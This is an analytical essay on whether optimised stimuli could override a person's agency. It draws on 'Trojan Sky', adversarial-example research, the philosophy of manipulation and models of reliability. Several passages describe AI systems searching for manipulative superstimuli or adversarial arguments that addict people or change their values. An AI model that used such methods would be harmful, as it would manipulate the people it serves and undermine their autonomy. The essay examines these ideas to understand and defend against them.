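# Could an optimised stimulus override a person's agency? Control, manipulation and ordinary persuasion

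## The question and the terms it needs

Adverts, sermons, news feeds and conversations change what people do, usually by giving them something to consider, want or fear, after which they decide how to act. Science fiction writers have long asked whether a stimulus could bypass that decision, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now seriously debate the question. If a person or machine searched hard enough for the right image, sound, feed or conversation, could the result dependably make people act against their own decision-making? Would that differ from persuasion in kind, or only in degree?

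An *optimised stimulus* is anything perceptible that someone has searched for or adjusted to produce a chosen effect on the perceiver. *Agency* is a person's continuing ability to use their own perceptions, reasons and aims to control what they do. The dispute is about whether an optimised stimulus could override agency, and how.

### "Trojan Sky" and its ancestors

The short story "Trojan Sky" describes an extreme case, in which seeing certain patterns can overwrite a human mind. The podcast Manifold introduces its author, Richard Ngo, as an independent AI researcher and philosopher who used to work on OpenAI's governance team. In the story, the patterns flicker on the skins of animals that villagers call screensnakes and fill the night sky, so children grow up reciting rules about where not to look. A few minutes' exposure turns a person into a "glitcher", a slack, twitching creature that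 can no longer speak and whose moans and finger movements can infect others.

A boy of thirteen stares at a screensnake for long enough that it should have killed him, but he feels fine. His village exiles him. He finds an old man named Shaman, who also seems immune and experiments on captive glitchers in the hope of a cure. They work together for months and begin to decipher the glitchers' language. Then Shaman, in a moment of lucidity, tells the boy that nobody is immune, and that the two of them are a subtler kind of glitcher who can pass as ordinary people and are clever enough to work out how to make more. The boy kills him, burns their notes in the desert, stabs himself and dies looking at the stars.

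The idea has a long history. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Basilisks*, named after the mythical creature that kills with a glance, traces it through dozens of works, including David Langford's 1988 story "Blit", in which images kill whoever looks at them. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* Langford recalls reading an account of Gödel's theorem as a logical Trojan horse that crashes a system of mathematical proof, as well as a good deal about the failings of pattern-recognition software. He combined the two and imagined a picture that would crash the brain's recognition system. He also wrote that he hoped such pictures were impossible.

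In the comments under Ngo's story, readers argued about whether an image could do what the story describes. One began by doubting it, thought through the causal paths from eye to behaviour, and changed their mind by the end of the comment. Others answered that nobody has found an image with anything like that power over people. Ngo attributed the glitchers' clumsiness to the inherent difficulty of overwriting someone's cognition with a brief visual stimulus.

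### What it means to optimise a stimulus

The argument relies on the discovery of *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a recognition system makes a mistake of their choosing. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda that a neural network labels correctly. After someone makes a small, calculated change to the picture, the network gives the wrong answer, even though the two versions look identical to a person.

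The choice can be loose or strict. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) sets this out in the usual notation. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ the picture, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change, with a limit $\epsilon$ on how large the change may be. An untargeted attack needs only

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon,$$

so that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack needs $f(x+\delta) = y_{\text{tgt}}$, where $y_{\text{tgt}}$ is one particular wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand.

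Optimising means searching for $\delta$. An attacker who can inspect the network's inner workings can calculate which small change to the picture raises the network's error most. Without that access, the attacker has to experiment. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a simple example with handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 numbers. The method uses only the network's output. It starts from a picture of a 6 that the network labels correctly and makes small random changes, step by step, until the picture looks like an 8 to a human reader but the network mislabels it.

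That detail matters for human targets because we can observe how people respond, even though no one has a wiring diagram of a living person's brain from which to calculate the right picture. A newspaper that tries two headlines and keeps the one that draws more clicks is crudely optimising a stimulus. An AI system could repeat the same process with many more candidates and adjust them to individual readers.

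The size of the change needed depends on the system. For a class of image networks with random weights, Daniely and Mehalel proved that a change of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ will usually flip the answer, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. With a million values, that is about a thousandth of the input's length, and a single calculated step finds it. The theorem covers untrained networks, so it shows that the weakness can exist without bad training data. It applies to brains only by analogy, because a brain is not a classifier with ten outputs and misreading a picture is not an action.

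### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The everyday words for influence also need definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Tonya, who plans to do one thing, and Irving, who wants her to do another. If Irving offers considerations that Tonya can assess and reject, he is using *persuasion*. If he threatens to hurt her, he is using *coercion*, because she understands her situation but he has made refusal too dangerous. Irving also has many other tactics. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People ordinarily call these tactics *manipulation*. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but manipulation is roughly influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable.

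None of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's deliberation. If he makes her feel guilty, she still weighs the guilt against her plans, and she may decide to live with it. The encyclopedia contrasts this with subliminal advertising and hypnosis as popular culture portrays them, where a hidden message produces the behaviour without any deliberation. It says the real effectiveness of such methods is "almost certainly wildly exaggerated". So ordinary manipulation does not work like the popular picture of mind control, and subliminal advertising and hypnosis probably don't either.

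### Crash, override and co-option

A stimulus could defeat or exploit a person's agency in several ways, and they call for very different degrees of control.

A *crash* disrupts agency without directing the person to any particular act. Langford's images do this in fiction. Flashing lights can do it in real life by setting off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so crashes through the senses are possible, at least in susceptible people. In an *override*, the stimulus, rather than the person's weighing of reasons, determines what the person does. A. E. van Vogt imagined this in the 1940s with his "nerve lines", which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes as simple patterns that implant hypnotic commands in whoever views them. In *co-option*, the influence works through the person's own reasoning and aims, which then serve the influencer. For example, a con artist co-opts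 a careful saver's prudence by convincing her that a fake bank is the safe place for her money.

Computer security has a parallel to the first two. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on AI systems, separates an "availability breakdown", which stops users from getting timely and reliable service, from an "integrity violation", which makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. Adversarial examples are integrity violations. An attacker who can bring a system down can't necessarily steer it. The same is true of people, so seizures are poor evidence that nerve lines are possible.

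"Trojan Sky" contains all three. Ordinary glitchers have mostly crashed, though they retain the useful behaviour of drawing in more victims. Shaman and the boy are closer to co-option. One reader suggested that the attack had given them little more than an interest in glitchers and relied on their own intelligence for the rest, and Ngo replied that he had intended almost exactly that. The pair's curiosity, their gratitude to each other and their wish to save humanity all advance the research.

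A rough way to tell co-option from override is by what the person does after learning the truth. If an influencer has been using the person's own aims, the person will stop or at least try to, whereas someone overridden by a stimulus will carry on. By that test the boy still has a good deal of agency, since he destroys the work as soon as he understands it. But he has also been sleepwalking to the glitchers' room at night, which he didn't do for any reason of his own.

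Mixed cases also appear outside Ngo's story. Langford's mock newsgroup guide, *comp.basilisk FAQ*, mentions J. B. Priestley's novel *The Shapes of Sleep* (1962), about shapes intended for advertising that compel particular emotions. A viewer who was made to feel an emotion by such a shape could still decide what to buy.

### Four measures of an influence

Talk of mind control tends to run together four quantities that can vary independently.

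The *size* of an effect is how much it changes the chance that a person does something. If Tonya would go along with Irving 20 per cent of the time when he leaves her alone and 30 per cent of the time when he nags, the size is ten percentage points. The *share* is the proportion of exposed people whom the influence affects at all. An average cannot separate size from share. If a video raises the rate of some act from 20 to 30 per cent among a thousand viewers, every viewer may have become slightly more willing, or a hundred who would have refused may have lost all control over the choice while the other nine hundred were unaffected. Only the second case involves an override.

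*Persistence* is how long the effect lasts after exposure ends. *Precision* is how specific a behaviour the influencer can choose. One can measure precision in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices the influencer gets to make. Making somebody vaguely uneasy takes very few bits. Picking which of ten digits a network will wrongly report takes a little over three. Picking one errand out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten, and a plan with many steps takes more.

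Real influences score high on some of these measures and low on others. The flashing light has a drastic effect on a small share of people and almost no precision. Advertising reaches nearly everyone and can specify the brand, but its effect on each person may be slight. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Michael Phillips, who in 1997 assembled a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers. The fictional patterns in "Trojan Sky" score near the maximum on size, share and persistence, but low on precision. Shaman thinks the attackers don't need precision, because enough glitchers will eventually finish humanity off.

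A dependable override would have to do well on all four. It would need a large effect on most of the people exposed to it, and the effect would have to be an act that somebody chose. It would also have to last until the act was complete, so for anything longer than a reflex, the induced behaviour would have to hold more reliably than the person's own decisions.

### Between ordinary and global manipulation

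Philosophers have written about total control of a person, though seldom about control through posters or videos. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes *ordinary manipulation*, which includes Irving's tactics and similar ones, from *global manipulation*, the wholesale programming or reprogramming of a person's mental states. Global manipulation comes from the literature on free will, where philosophers imagine it happening through supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain, or radical indoctrination. Most readers feel that the victim has lost free will. Some philosophers use that intuition to argue that free will is incompatible with determinism, because living in a deterministic universe would be relevantly like being such a victim.

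An optimised stimulus of the "Trojan Sky" kind falls between these two kinds of manipulation. Its effect is global, but it arrives through an everyday channel, as something to look at or listen to. Neither body of work quite covers that combination. In the free will cases, the author stipulates that the reprogramming succeeds, so the question of whether it could succeed doesn't arise. In the ordinary cases, the target's mind keeps working throughout, and the question is what makes the influence wrong. According to the encyclopedia, few people have explored how the two kinds relate. With an optimised stimulus, how much control the channel can deliver is an empirical question, and the existing answers fall into three broad views.

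According to the *override view*, the brain is a physical system like any other, and the senses carry so much information into it that a capable enough search would find an input that takes control of what a person does. According to the *resistance view*, sights and sounds affect action mainly through what the person takes them to be, and brains differ from one another and drift back to normal, so a stimulus might confuse or even incapacitate people but could not reliably make them take a chosen course of action. According to the *persuasion view*, an influencer doesn't need to override anyone's agency, because it can get people to do what it wants by arguing, rewarding, flattering and befriending them well enough, while they continue to exercise their agency.

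## Why an induced behaviour would have to be more reliable than the person's own decisions

One of the commenters on "Trojan Sky" who argued that mind-controlling images could exist thought a powerful enough searcher could find a sequence of images that makes neurons work together on a new pattern of behaviour, though a pattern far outside normal human behaviour might take minutes of exposure. For this to happen, the commenter wrote, the agency of the induced pattern "would have to be more reliable than the person's native agency". The commenter thought a good enough searcher could probably achieve this. A sceptic can accept the same condition but doubt that anything on a screen will ever meet it.

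People notice when their actions drift from what they want, and they correct them. They still do this when a stimulus prompted the action. So an induced behaviour that takes more than a moment has to keep overcoming these corrections until it is finished.

### How people correct their own course

In perceptual control theory, behaviour is how people keep what they perceive close to what they want. Its followers demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. In the version in *Do it yourself*, a set of instructions for trying it at home, two people each hold one end. The Controller tries to keep the knot exactly over a mark, while the Experimenter disturbs it by moving the other end in any horizontal direction. Every time the Experimenter pulls, the Controller has to pull the opposite way to keep the knot in place.

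People can usually correct a problem in several ways. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of bright light. The muscles of the iris reduce the light entering the eye, but a person can also turn their eyes or head away, move into the shade or put on sunglasses. An influence that blocked one of these responses would leave the others. If it blocked each of the four 90 per cent of the time, independently, it would block all four at once only about 66 per cent of the time. Making the person stop minding the glare would be more effective, because then all four would go unused.

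A person can also be in control without correcting anything. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) revives Harry Frankfurt's 1978 account, on which a movement is a person's action if it happens under their guidance. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may never touch the wheel, but is still guiding the car if "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so. This makes it harder to tell when an influence has overridden someone's control. A shopper who hums an advert's jingle all afternoon is still in control, since she could stop and has no reason to. An induced behaviour tests a person's agency only if the person would want to stop it.

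Frankfurt also allowed for purposive behaviour guided by a mechanism other than the person, one ready to make its own adjustments. An induced pattern's "agency" would have to be roughly of this kind, since something in the pattern would have to compensate when the person pulled away.

### Two readings of "more reliable"

Shepherd's *The contours of control* (2013) measures a person's control over an intention by how often they would carry it out successfully across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. A single success is poor evidence of control. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. To judge his control, we would ask how often he would hit another if the ball came in slightly faster or an inch higher. If a picture once made a viewer leave the room, that might also be a fluke.

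The measure depends on how closely the result has to match the intention. Shepherd's darts player, Bill, hits the bullseye 11 times in 100, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. An induced pattern could likewise reliably make people restless but almost always fail to make them post a particular letter. The measure also depends on the surroundings. Shepherd mentions an amateur who plays well in his own pub with his own darts but does much worse elsewhere. A pattern that worked in a dark, quiet room might fail when the person walked down a busy street.

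A person's own reliability also varies with their motives. Shepherd distinguishes "hot" control, when other motives pull against the intention, from "cold" control, when none do. Jim, for example, intends to lose 15 pounds in a month, but he loves strong beer after dinner and loses only 7. An influence would have to overcome very little resistance to get Jim to have another beer, but it would have to overcome one of his most dependable dispositions to get him to walk into traffic. An induced pattern of behaviour that the person objects to always has to operate in hot conditions, because whatever the person wants instead is an interfering motive.

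The comment's phrase can mean two things. On the weak reading, the person is more likely than not to be doing what the pattern dictates at a randomly chosen moment. On the strong reading, the pattern gets plans carried out as dependably as the person carries out their own. Simple arithmetic shows how far apart these readings are.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose an induced plan has $n$ steps, such as finding the keys, leaving the house and catching a bus. The pattern wins each step with probability $p$, each step is an independent contest, and a single loss ends the plan. The chance of completing the plan is then $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula for language models working through long tasks. They also turn it round to give the number of steps $H$ that a system can complete with probability $s$:

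$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50-step plan to succeed half the time, $p$, the chance that the pattern wins a given step, has to be $0.5^{1/50}$, or about 98.6 per cent. If the pattern wins 90 per cent of steps, the plan succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time, and about half of all attempts fail by the seventh step. If it wins 51 per cent, which is enough for the weak reading, the chance of success is about two in a million billion. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured $p$ for a behaviour of this kind.

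Small error rates add up in real systems. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as words came in one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without working anything out first, even the best of them had gone wrong in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

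The formula leaves out people's ability to correct mistakes in their own plans. Someone who gets one step in ten wrong while cooking a 50-step meal would fail 99.5 per cent of the time if they couldn't repeat a step. Because they can, they finish the meal after about 56 attempts at steps, on average. An induced plan might sometimes get a second try too, but the person's habit of correction would tend to disrupt it. Whenever the stimulus fails to induce a step, the person regains control and may sit down, phone a friend or look away from the screen, which makes the next step harder to induce.

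Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant chance of failure per minute instead of per step. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the longest task a system can complete 99 per cent of the time is about a seventieth as long as the longest it can complete half the time. So a pattern that could hold someone for an hour in half of all attempts could hold them for only about 50 seconds in 99 per cent of attempts.

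Ord thought a constant failure rate fitted the results of AI agents on a set of software and research tasks fairly well, but people's success declined more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but people still completed more than 20 per cent. Ord suggests one explanation is that people are better at correcting earlier failures. If that is right, the strong reading is hard to satisfy, and it gets harder as the plan gets longer.

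### Capture and recovery

Counting steps makes sense for a plan, but an influence may also come and go over a day. A model with two states describes this better. At any moment, either the person controls their behaviour or the pattern does. The *capture rate*, $c$, is the chance per minute that the pattern takes hold of someone who is in control of themselves. The *recovery rate*, $r$, is the chance per minute that someone under the pattern's control gets free. In the long run, switches in each direction have to balance. If the pattern is in control for a share $x$ of the time, then $c(1-x) = rx$, and so

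$$x = \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

With $r = 0.02$ per minute, the average spell of capture lasts 50 minutes. The pattern then occupies about 5 per cent of the person's time if the capture rate $c$ is 0.001, and about 71 per cent if it is 0.05. The weak reading requires only that $c$ be greater than $r$.

The strong reading depends instead on the chance that a spell lasts for $t$ minutes, which is $e^{-rt}$. This chance doesn't depend on the capture rate. The table uses invented rates to show the difference this makes.

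| Capture rate (per minute) | Recovery rate (per minute) | Share of time captured | Average length of a spell | Chance that a spell lasts 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 5% | 50 minutes | 0.007% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 71% | 50 minutes | 0.007% |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 71% | 42 hours | 83% |

If the capture and recovery rates are both fairly high, the pattern is in control for most of the day, but almost never long enough at a stretch to finish a day's work. Exposing someone to more stimuli raises the capture rate, but only a lower recovery rate makes each spell of control longer. A pattern that could resume a plan after an interruption might still complete it eventually, though the person would have time between spells to undo the work.

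Much of the disagreement in the comments on Ngo's story was in effect about the recovery rate. One sceptical reader pointed out that hypnosis ends on its own because the brain tends back towards its baseline, and argued that implanting a mechanism that sustained itself indefinitely would take great precision. Another commenter, who took the danger more seriously, agreed that people normally steer themselves back towards the behaviour they prefer, strongly enough that manipulation can't persist. In the two-state model, setting the capture rate to zero represents someone walking away from the stimulus. A person with a 71 per cent chance of being under the pattern's control when they left, and a recovery rate of 0.02, would have about a 2 per cent chance of still being under it three hours later.

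But a person's baseline can change. People come back from a war or a year abroad with different habits and wishes, and after a bad day they drift back to those rather than to the ones they had before they left. If an influence changed the baseline, this drift wouldn't undo its effect. The influence would also be harder to call an override, since the person would be correcting towards the new aims.

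### When one win leads to the next

In both models, what has already happened doesn't affect what happens next. Winning step 12 makes step 13 no easier, and someone in their third hour of capture is as likely to recover in the next minute as someone in their third minute. If capture sustains itself, neither assumption holds, and winning one step may be enough.

Suppose a pattern wins the first step only 10 per cent of the time, but then wins each of the other 49 steps 99.9 per cent of the time. It will complete the plan in about 9.5 per cent of attempts, which is 18 times the success rate of a pattern that independently wins each step 90 per cent of the time. The reliability condition still applies to a pattern like this, but almost entirely to the steps after the first.

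One failure can also make later failures more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards, though models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect. An induced plan might fail in a similar way if breaking free once made it easier for a person to break free again.

To find out whether an influence was self-sustaining, the natural thing would be to check whether people's recovery rate falls the longer they have been under it. Research on AI agents has already run into a problem with that kind of inference. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. This was the Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length $t$ is

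$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the timescale. When $k$ is 1 the failure rate is constant, and when $k$ is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If an induced pattern held someone for an hour in half of attempts, it would hold them for eight hours in 0.4 per cent of attempts with a constant recovery rate ($k$ = 1), but in about 9 per cent with a $k$ of 0.6.

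However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a curve can't establish that the failure rate falls within any single task. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because attempts at harder tasks fail early and the remaining attempts are mostly at easier ones. The same could happen with people. If half of those under some influence recover at a rate of 0.05 per minute and half at 0.005, the average recovery rate among those still captured starts at 0.0275 and drops to about 0.008 after an hour, although nobody's own rate has changed. Similarly, if most people who leave a closed group leave early, the group may be gaining more control over those who stay, or the people it never suited may already have left.

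Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within every task, and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, then the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. A consistent departure from this equality suggests that the failure rate rises or falls during a task. But the method requires independent runs, and repeated runs with the same person wouldn't be independent, because the person would remember the first one.

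Short tests could mislead in another way. In four experiments on two language models, Zhao found that the models were less accurate on the same early steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. If people under an influence responded similarly, an experimenter who tested one small step on its own would overestimate the chance of getting them to take that step as part of a long plan.

### Ways round the condition

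An influencer who wants a single act that can't be undone needs to succeed only once. With a capture rate of 0.001 per minute and a recovery rate of 0.02 per minute, the pattern is in control only 5 per cent of the time, but there is about a 62 per cent chance that it takes hold at least once in 16 waking hours. If a minute is long enough to send a payment, the person's self-control during the rest of the day may not help. The period of control must still coincide with an opportunity, and the pattern must produce that particular act. Delays are a good defence because they turn one step into several. A bank that holds large transfers for a day gives the customer a day to recover and cancel.

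*Repeated exposure* gives a weak stimulus more chances to work. A stimulus that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts. But people get used to a repeated stimulus. If each attempt were half as likely to work as the last, the chance of it ever working would stay below 2 per cent, however long the influencer kept trying.

The condition compares two reliabilities, so an influencer could also meet it by lowering the person's own. The commenter suggested something like this: pushing a person's mental representations so far from normal that their original personality lost its coherence. This is efficient in the two-state model, where dividing the recovery rate by 50 raises the share of time captured as much as multiplying the capture rate by 50, and also makes each spell of capture 50 times as long. But a long plan needs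 memory, attention and judgement, the same faculties people use to notice that something is wrong. Damaging them tends to cause a crash, and someone who can't remember where they are going won't complete a 50-step plan, whether it is their own or the influencer's.

An influencer who doesn't care who responds can make up for low reliability by targeting many people. A message that changes the behaviour of one person in a thousand will change the behaviour of about a thousand people if it reaches a million, without reliably controlling any of them.

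*Co-option* uses a person's own control instead of competing with it, as the rubber bands can also show. If the two bands are equally stretchy, the Controller can keep the knot still only by mirroring the Experimenter's movements, so if the Experimenter slowly traces a circle, the Controller will trace one too. The Experimenter has then precisely chosen the path of the Controller's hand, while the Controller has done exactly what they set out to do. *Do it yourself* even tells the Experimenter that the object isn't to prevent the Controller from controlling. A more reliable Controller will trace a better circle. This influence lasts only as long as the Controller cares about the knot and not about where their finger goes.

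The condition therefore applies only to the sustained override of a particular person, and for that case we can state it exactly. Suppose a pattern must keep someone for $t$ minutes without a break on a course they would otherwise abandon, and must succeed with probability $s$. The person's average recovery rate over that time can then be no higher than $\ln(1/s)/t$, whether the rate is constant or falls. For an eight-hour plan that works half the time, this allows at most one recovery in about eleven and a half hours of capture. For a plan that works nine times in ten, it allows at most one in about three days.

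## The case that a strong enough stimulus could override a person

The commenter who stated the reliability condition also gave the fullest argument that a stimulus could meet it. The argument has four premises, some of which support it much better than others.

Every sight and sound changes the brain physically. Light, for example, makes cells in the eye send signals that alter the chemistry of the cells they reach, and according to the commenter, a change of mental state is nothing more than this kind of physical change. If so, no part of a person stands outside the brain and decides whether to let a stimulus in. This removes one reason for thinking an override is impossible, but it doesn't show that one is likely, since even reading a bus timetable changes the brain.

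The second premise is that artificial networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Brains are also networks that learned to recognise things from experience, so people who hold the override view expect brains to have similar weaknesses.

People are at least as steerable as advertisers and cult leaders have already shown, and both work with crude tools. Advertising may steer people only weakly, given Phillips's evidence that critics exaggerate its power. Cults are the better example because, in the commenter's view, they show people's self-correction failing under pressure from other humans alone. A sceptic replied that a cult responds to what its recruits do, reinforces it, and controls much of what they see and hear over a long period. If that is right, cults are evidence of what a long relationship can do to someone, which may be very different from what a few minutes of flashing patterns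 can do.

Finally, people did not evolve to resist an automated search for their weaknesses, which could test millions of variations. Our ancestors had to deal with liars, flatterers and bullies, who could try a few tricks on a few people and learned slowly which ones worked. People have looked at billions of pictures and none has ever taken control of anyone, but this is weaker evidence against the override view because hardly any of those pictures were optimised, and none with this kind of search.

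### How much the senses could carry

To support the argument, the commenter cited an online estimate that the visual system carries about 8 million bits per second, and treated this as an upper limit on how much control a stimulus could exert. Live Science reported a similar estimate of roughly 10 million bits per second for the human retina. Researchers calculated that the 100,000 cells that carry signals out of a guinea pig's retina transmit about 875,000 bits per second, then scaled this up because a human retina has about ten times as many of these cells.

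Behaviour involves far less information, which *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Other activities in the survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took in the arrangement of a scrambled cube at about 12 bits per second.

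These figures count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that hitting a different key changes the text, but hitting the same key slightly harder doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, the commenter's figure for vision would still be 800 times larger.

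One minute of viewing therefore carries about 480 million bits, compared with 600 bits of action. Estimates of the input vary enormously, partly because they apply to different points between the eye and awareness. *The restless brain* gives some of the lowest estimates.

| What the estimate covers | Bits per second | Bits in one minute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 96 billion | Zheng and Meister |
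| Optic nerve | 100 million or less | 6 billion or less | Zheng and Meister |
| Output of the retina | 10 million | 600 million | Live Science |
| Visual system | 8 million | 480 million | The commenter |
| Output of the retina | 1 million | 60 million | *The restless brain* |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 600,000 | *The restless brain* |
| Awareness | 100 or less | 6,000 or less | *The restless brain* |
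| Behaviour | 10 | 600 | Zheng and Meister |

At 10 bits per second, everything a person does in 16 waking hours amounts to 576,000 bits. The visual system could take in that much in about 0.07 seconds at the commenter's rate, about a minute at the rate for the visual cortex, or 96 minutes at 100 bits per second. So even on the low estimates, vision could carry detailed instructions.

A large number of possible stimuli doesn't guarantee that one of them would work. A smoke alarm with a high-definition camera for a sensor would take in millions of bits per second, but could only beep or stay silent. Let $F(x,b)=a$ mean that stimulus $x$ produces act $a$ in a person whose brain is in state $b$. The bandwidth argument is only about the number of possible values of $x$. An override also requires an $x$ that produces an act the person's own weighing of reasons wouldn't have produced. The influencer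 must be able to find that $x$, and there must be enough such stimuli for the influencer to choose which act $a$ will be.

Much of what the eyes take in may also leave little trace. Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains partly reorganised, but the stripes had only narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40. A brain that learned the new range perfectly would have gained $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious input might shape the brain in a way that avoids the 10-bit limit, but they say no one has convincingly proposed how.

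Bandwidth may not be the main obstacle. The sentence "there's a fire in the kitchen" carries about 30 bits by the typist's measure, and it will get most people out of a building because they understand it and have a reason to leave. A message can be short when it relies on abilities and motives the person already has. High bandwidth would matter mainly to an influencer who had to install behaviour that the person's own mind couldn't produce.

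### From artificial networks to brains

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that adversarial examples should make people worry about "manipulative superstimuli". A superstimulus is an exaggerated version of something that people or animals naturally respond to, which provokes a stronger response than the real thing. Sohl-Dickstein began his short talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) with his habit of scrolling through Twitter for two hours at a time, although its algorithm only rearranged existing posts. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that used his history of online interactions to generate video, sound and text live for his brain. He thought it could make him addicted or outraged, or get him to buy any brand of soda.

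He used adversarial examples, such as a picture of a bear that a network takes for a truck, to show that such precise control of a neural system is possible. To test whether people have a similar weakness, he and his colleagues showed them two pictures, neither of a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. They had altered one so that computer vision systems would take it for a cat, and the other so that the systems would take it for a truck. Alterations of one small size biased people's choices by 2 to 3 per cent.

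The result is evidence that brains and artificial networks share some weaknesses, but the effect was a slight bias, far weaker than compulsion. Nothing depended on which picture people chose, so they had no reason to resist. An override would have to work even when people had a reason to resist. The outcomes Sohl-Dickstein fears, such as addiction or buying a particular soda, could come about through co-option instead.

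A sceptic in the comments on Ngo's story thought this kind of transfer was evidence against mind-controlling images. The override view assumes that the brain has so many neurons, connected in such complex ways, that some input must be able to exploit it. But if the same altered picture misleads systems with very different wiring, the cause can't be a quirk of one system's wiring. The sceptic thought it had to be something shared by any system that is good at interpreting pictures. Perhaps the altered picture really does look slightly more like a cat.

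If so, when searchers practise on artificial networks, the pictures that also work on people are likely to work by resemblance. Pictures that exploit the wiring of a particular brain might have stronger effects, but artificial networks are a poor guide to finding them. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) found that pictures designed to fool artificial networks had essentially no effect on people or on monkeys' neurons. In the hardest of their three tasks, methods that used recordings from a monkey's brain were among the most effective.

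### Values as a target

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, extended the comparison from what people see to what they value. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial inputs and in situations unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Dai had previously thought people probably had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison suggested instead that people may behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of inputs and badly outside it.

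This could do harm without anyone intending it. An AI system that sincerely tried to find out what people like most might in effect be searching for adversarial examples. It might come up with something more addictive than any existing video game, or an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai thought the attacker had an advantage in deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can easily check whether someone has accepted a new value and so has a clear objective to optimise. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that.

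One reader asked what it could mean for values to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. A network that labels a bear as a truck is wrong about the bear, but there doesn't seem to be anything outside a person's values for them to be wrong about. Dai replied that values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and lead to something like random behaviour outside it, so it wouldn't be right to treat that behaviour as what the person really wants.

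Another reader argued that people's explicit reasoning should let them detect adversarial examples. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and thought this might often be enough to protect people from other people. But both can go wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. Dai doubted the check would work against much heavier optimisation.

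If Dai is right, an influencer could change the baseline that people correct towards, which would be dangerous but not strictly an override.

### How an override might take hold

The commenter proposed that a stimulus could push a person's mental representations (the patterns of brain activity that stand for things and situations) so far from normal that the original personality lost its coherence. The stimulus would then synchronise neurons so that the brain's spare capacity went into the new behaviour. The commenter imagined patterns in the sky that were beautiful at first, then overwhelming, and that took effect only with longer exposure. They guessed that nothing normal-sounding could have so severe an effect.

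This is conjecture. Nobody has observed such a process, and the commenter called their own claims sketches of hunches. Some of the neuroscience also counts against it. Zheng and Meister found "precious little evidence" that the brain contains sets of essentially identical neurons, and they note that a small stroke in the visual cortex can abolish vision in part of the visual field. The brain might not have much spare capacity for an induced pattern to occupy.

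The step from confusion to control has the least support. The commenter thought an attacker could more easily gain some influence over someone whose thinking had already crashed, but a crash, like a seizure, doesn't by itself give anyone control over what the person does next.

### Whether anyone could find the stimulus

Even if a stimulus exists that would take control of a particular person, someone still has to find it. The game Twenty Questions, which Zheng and Meister mention, illustrates how much feedback matters in a search. A player who gets answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among about a million. A player who could only guess items one at a time would need about 500,000 guesses on average.

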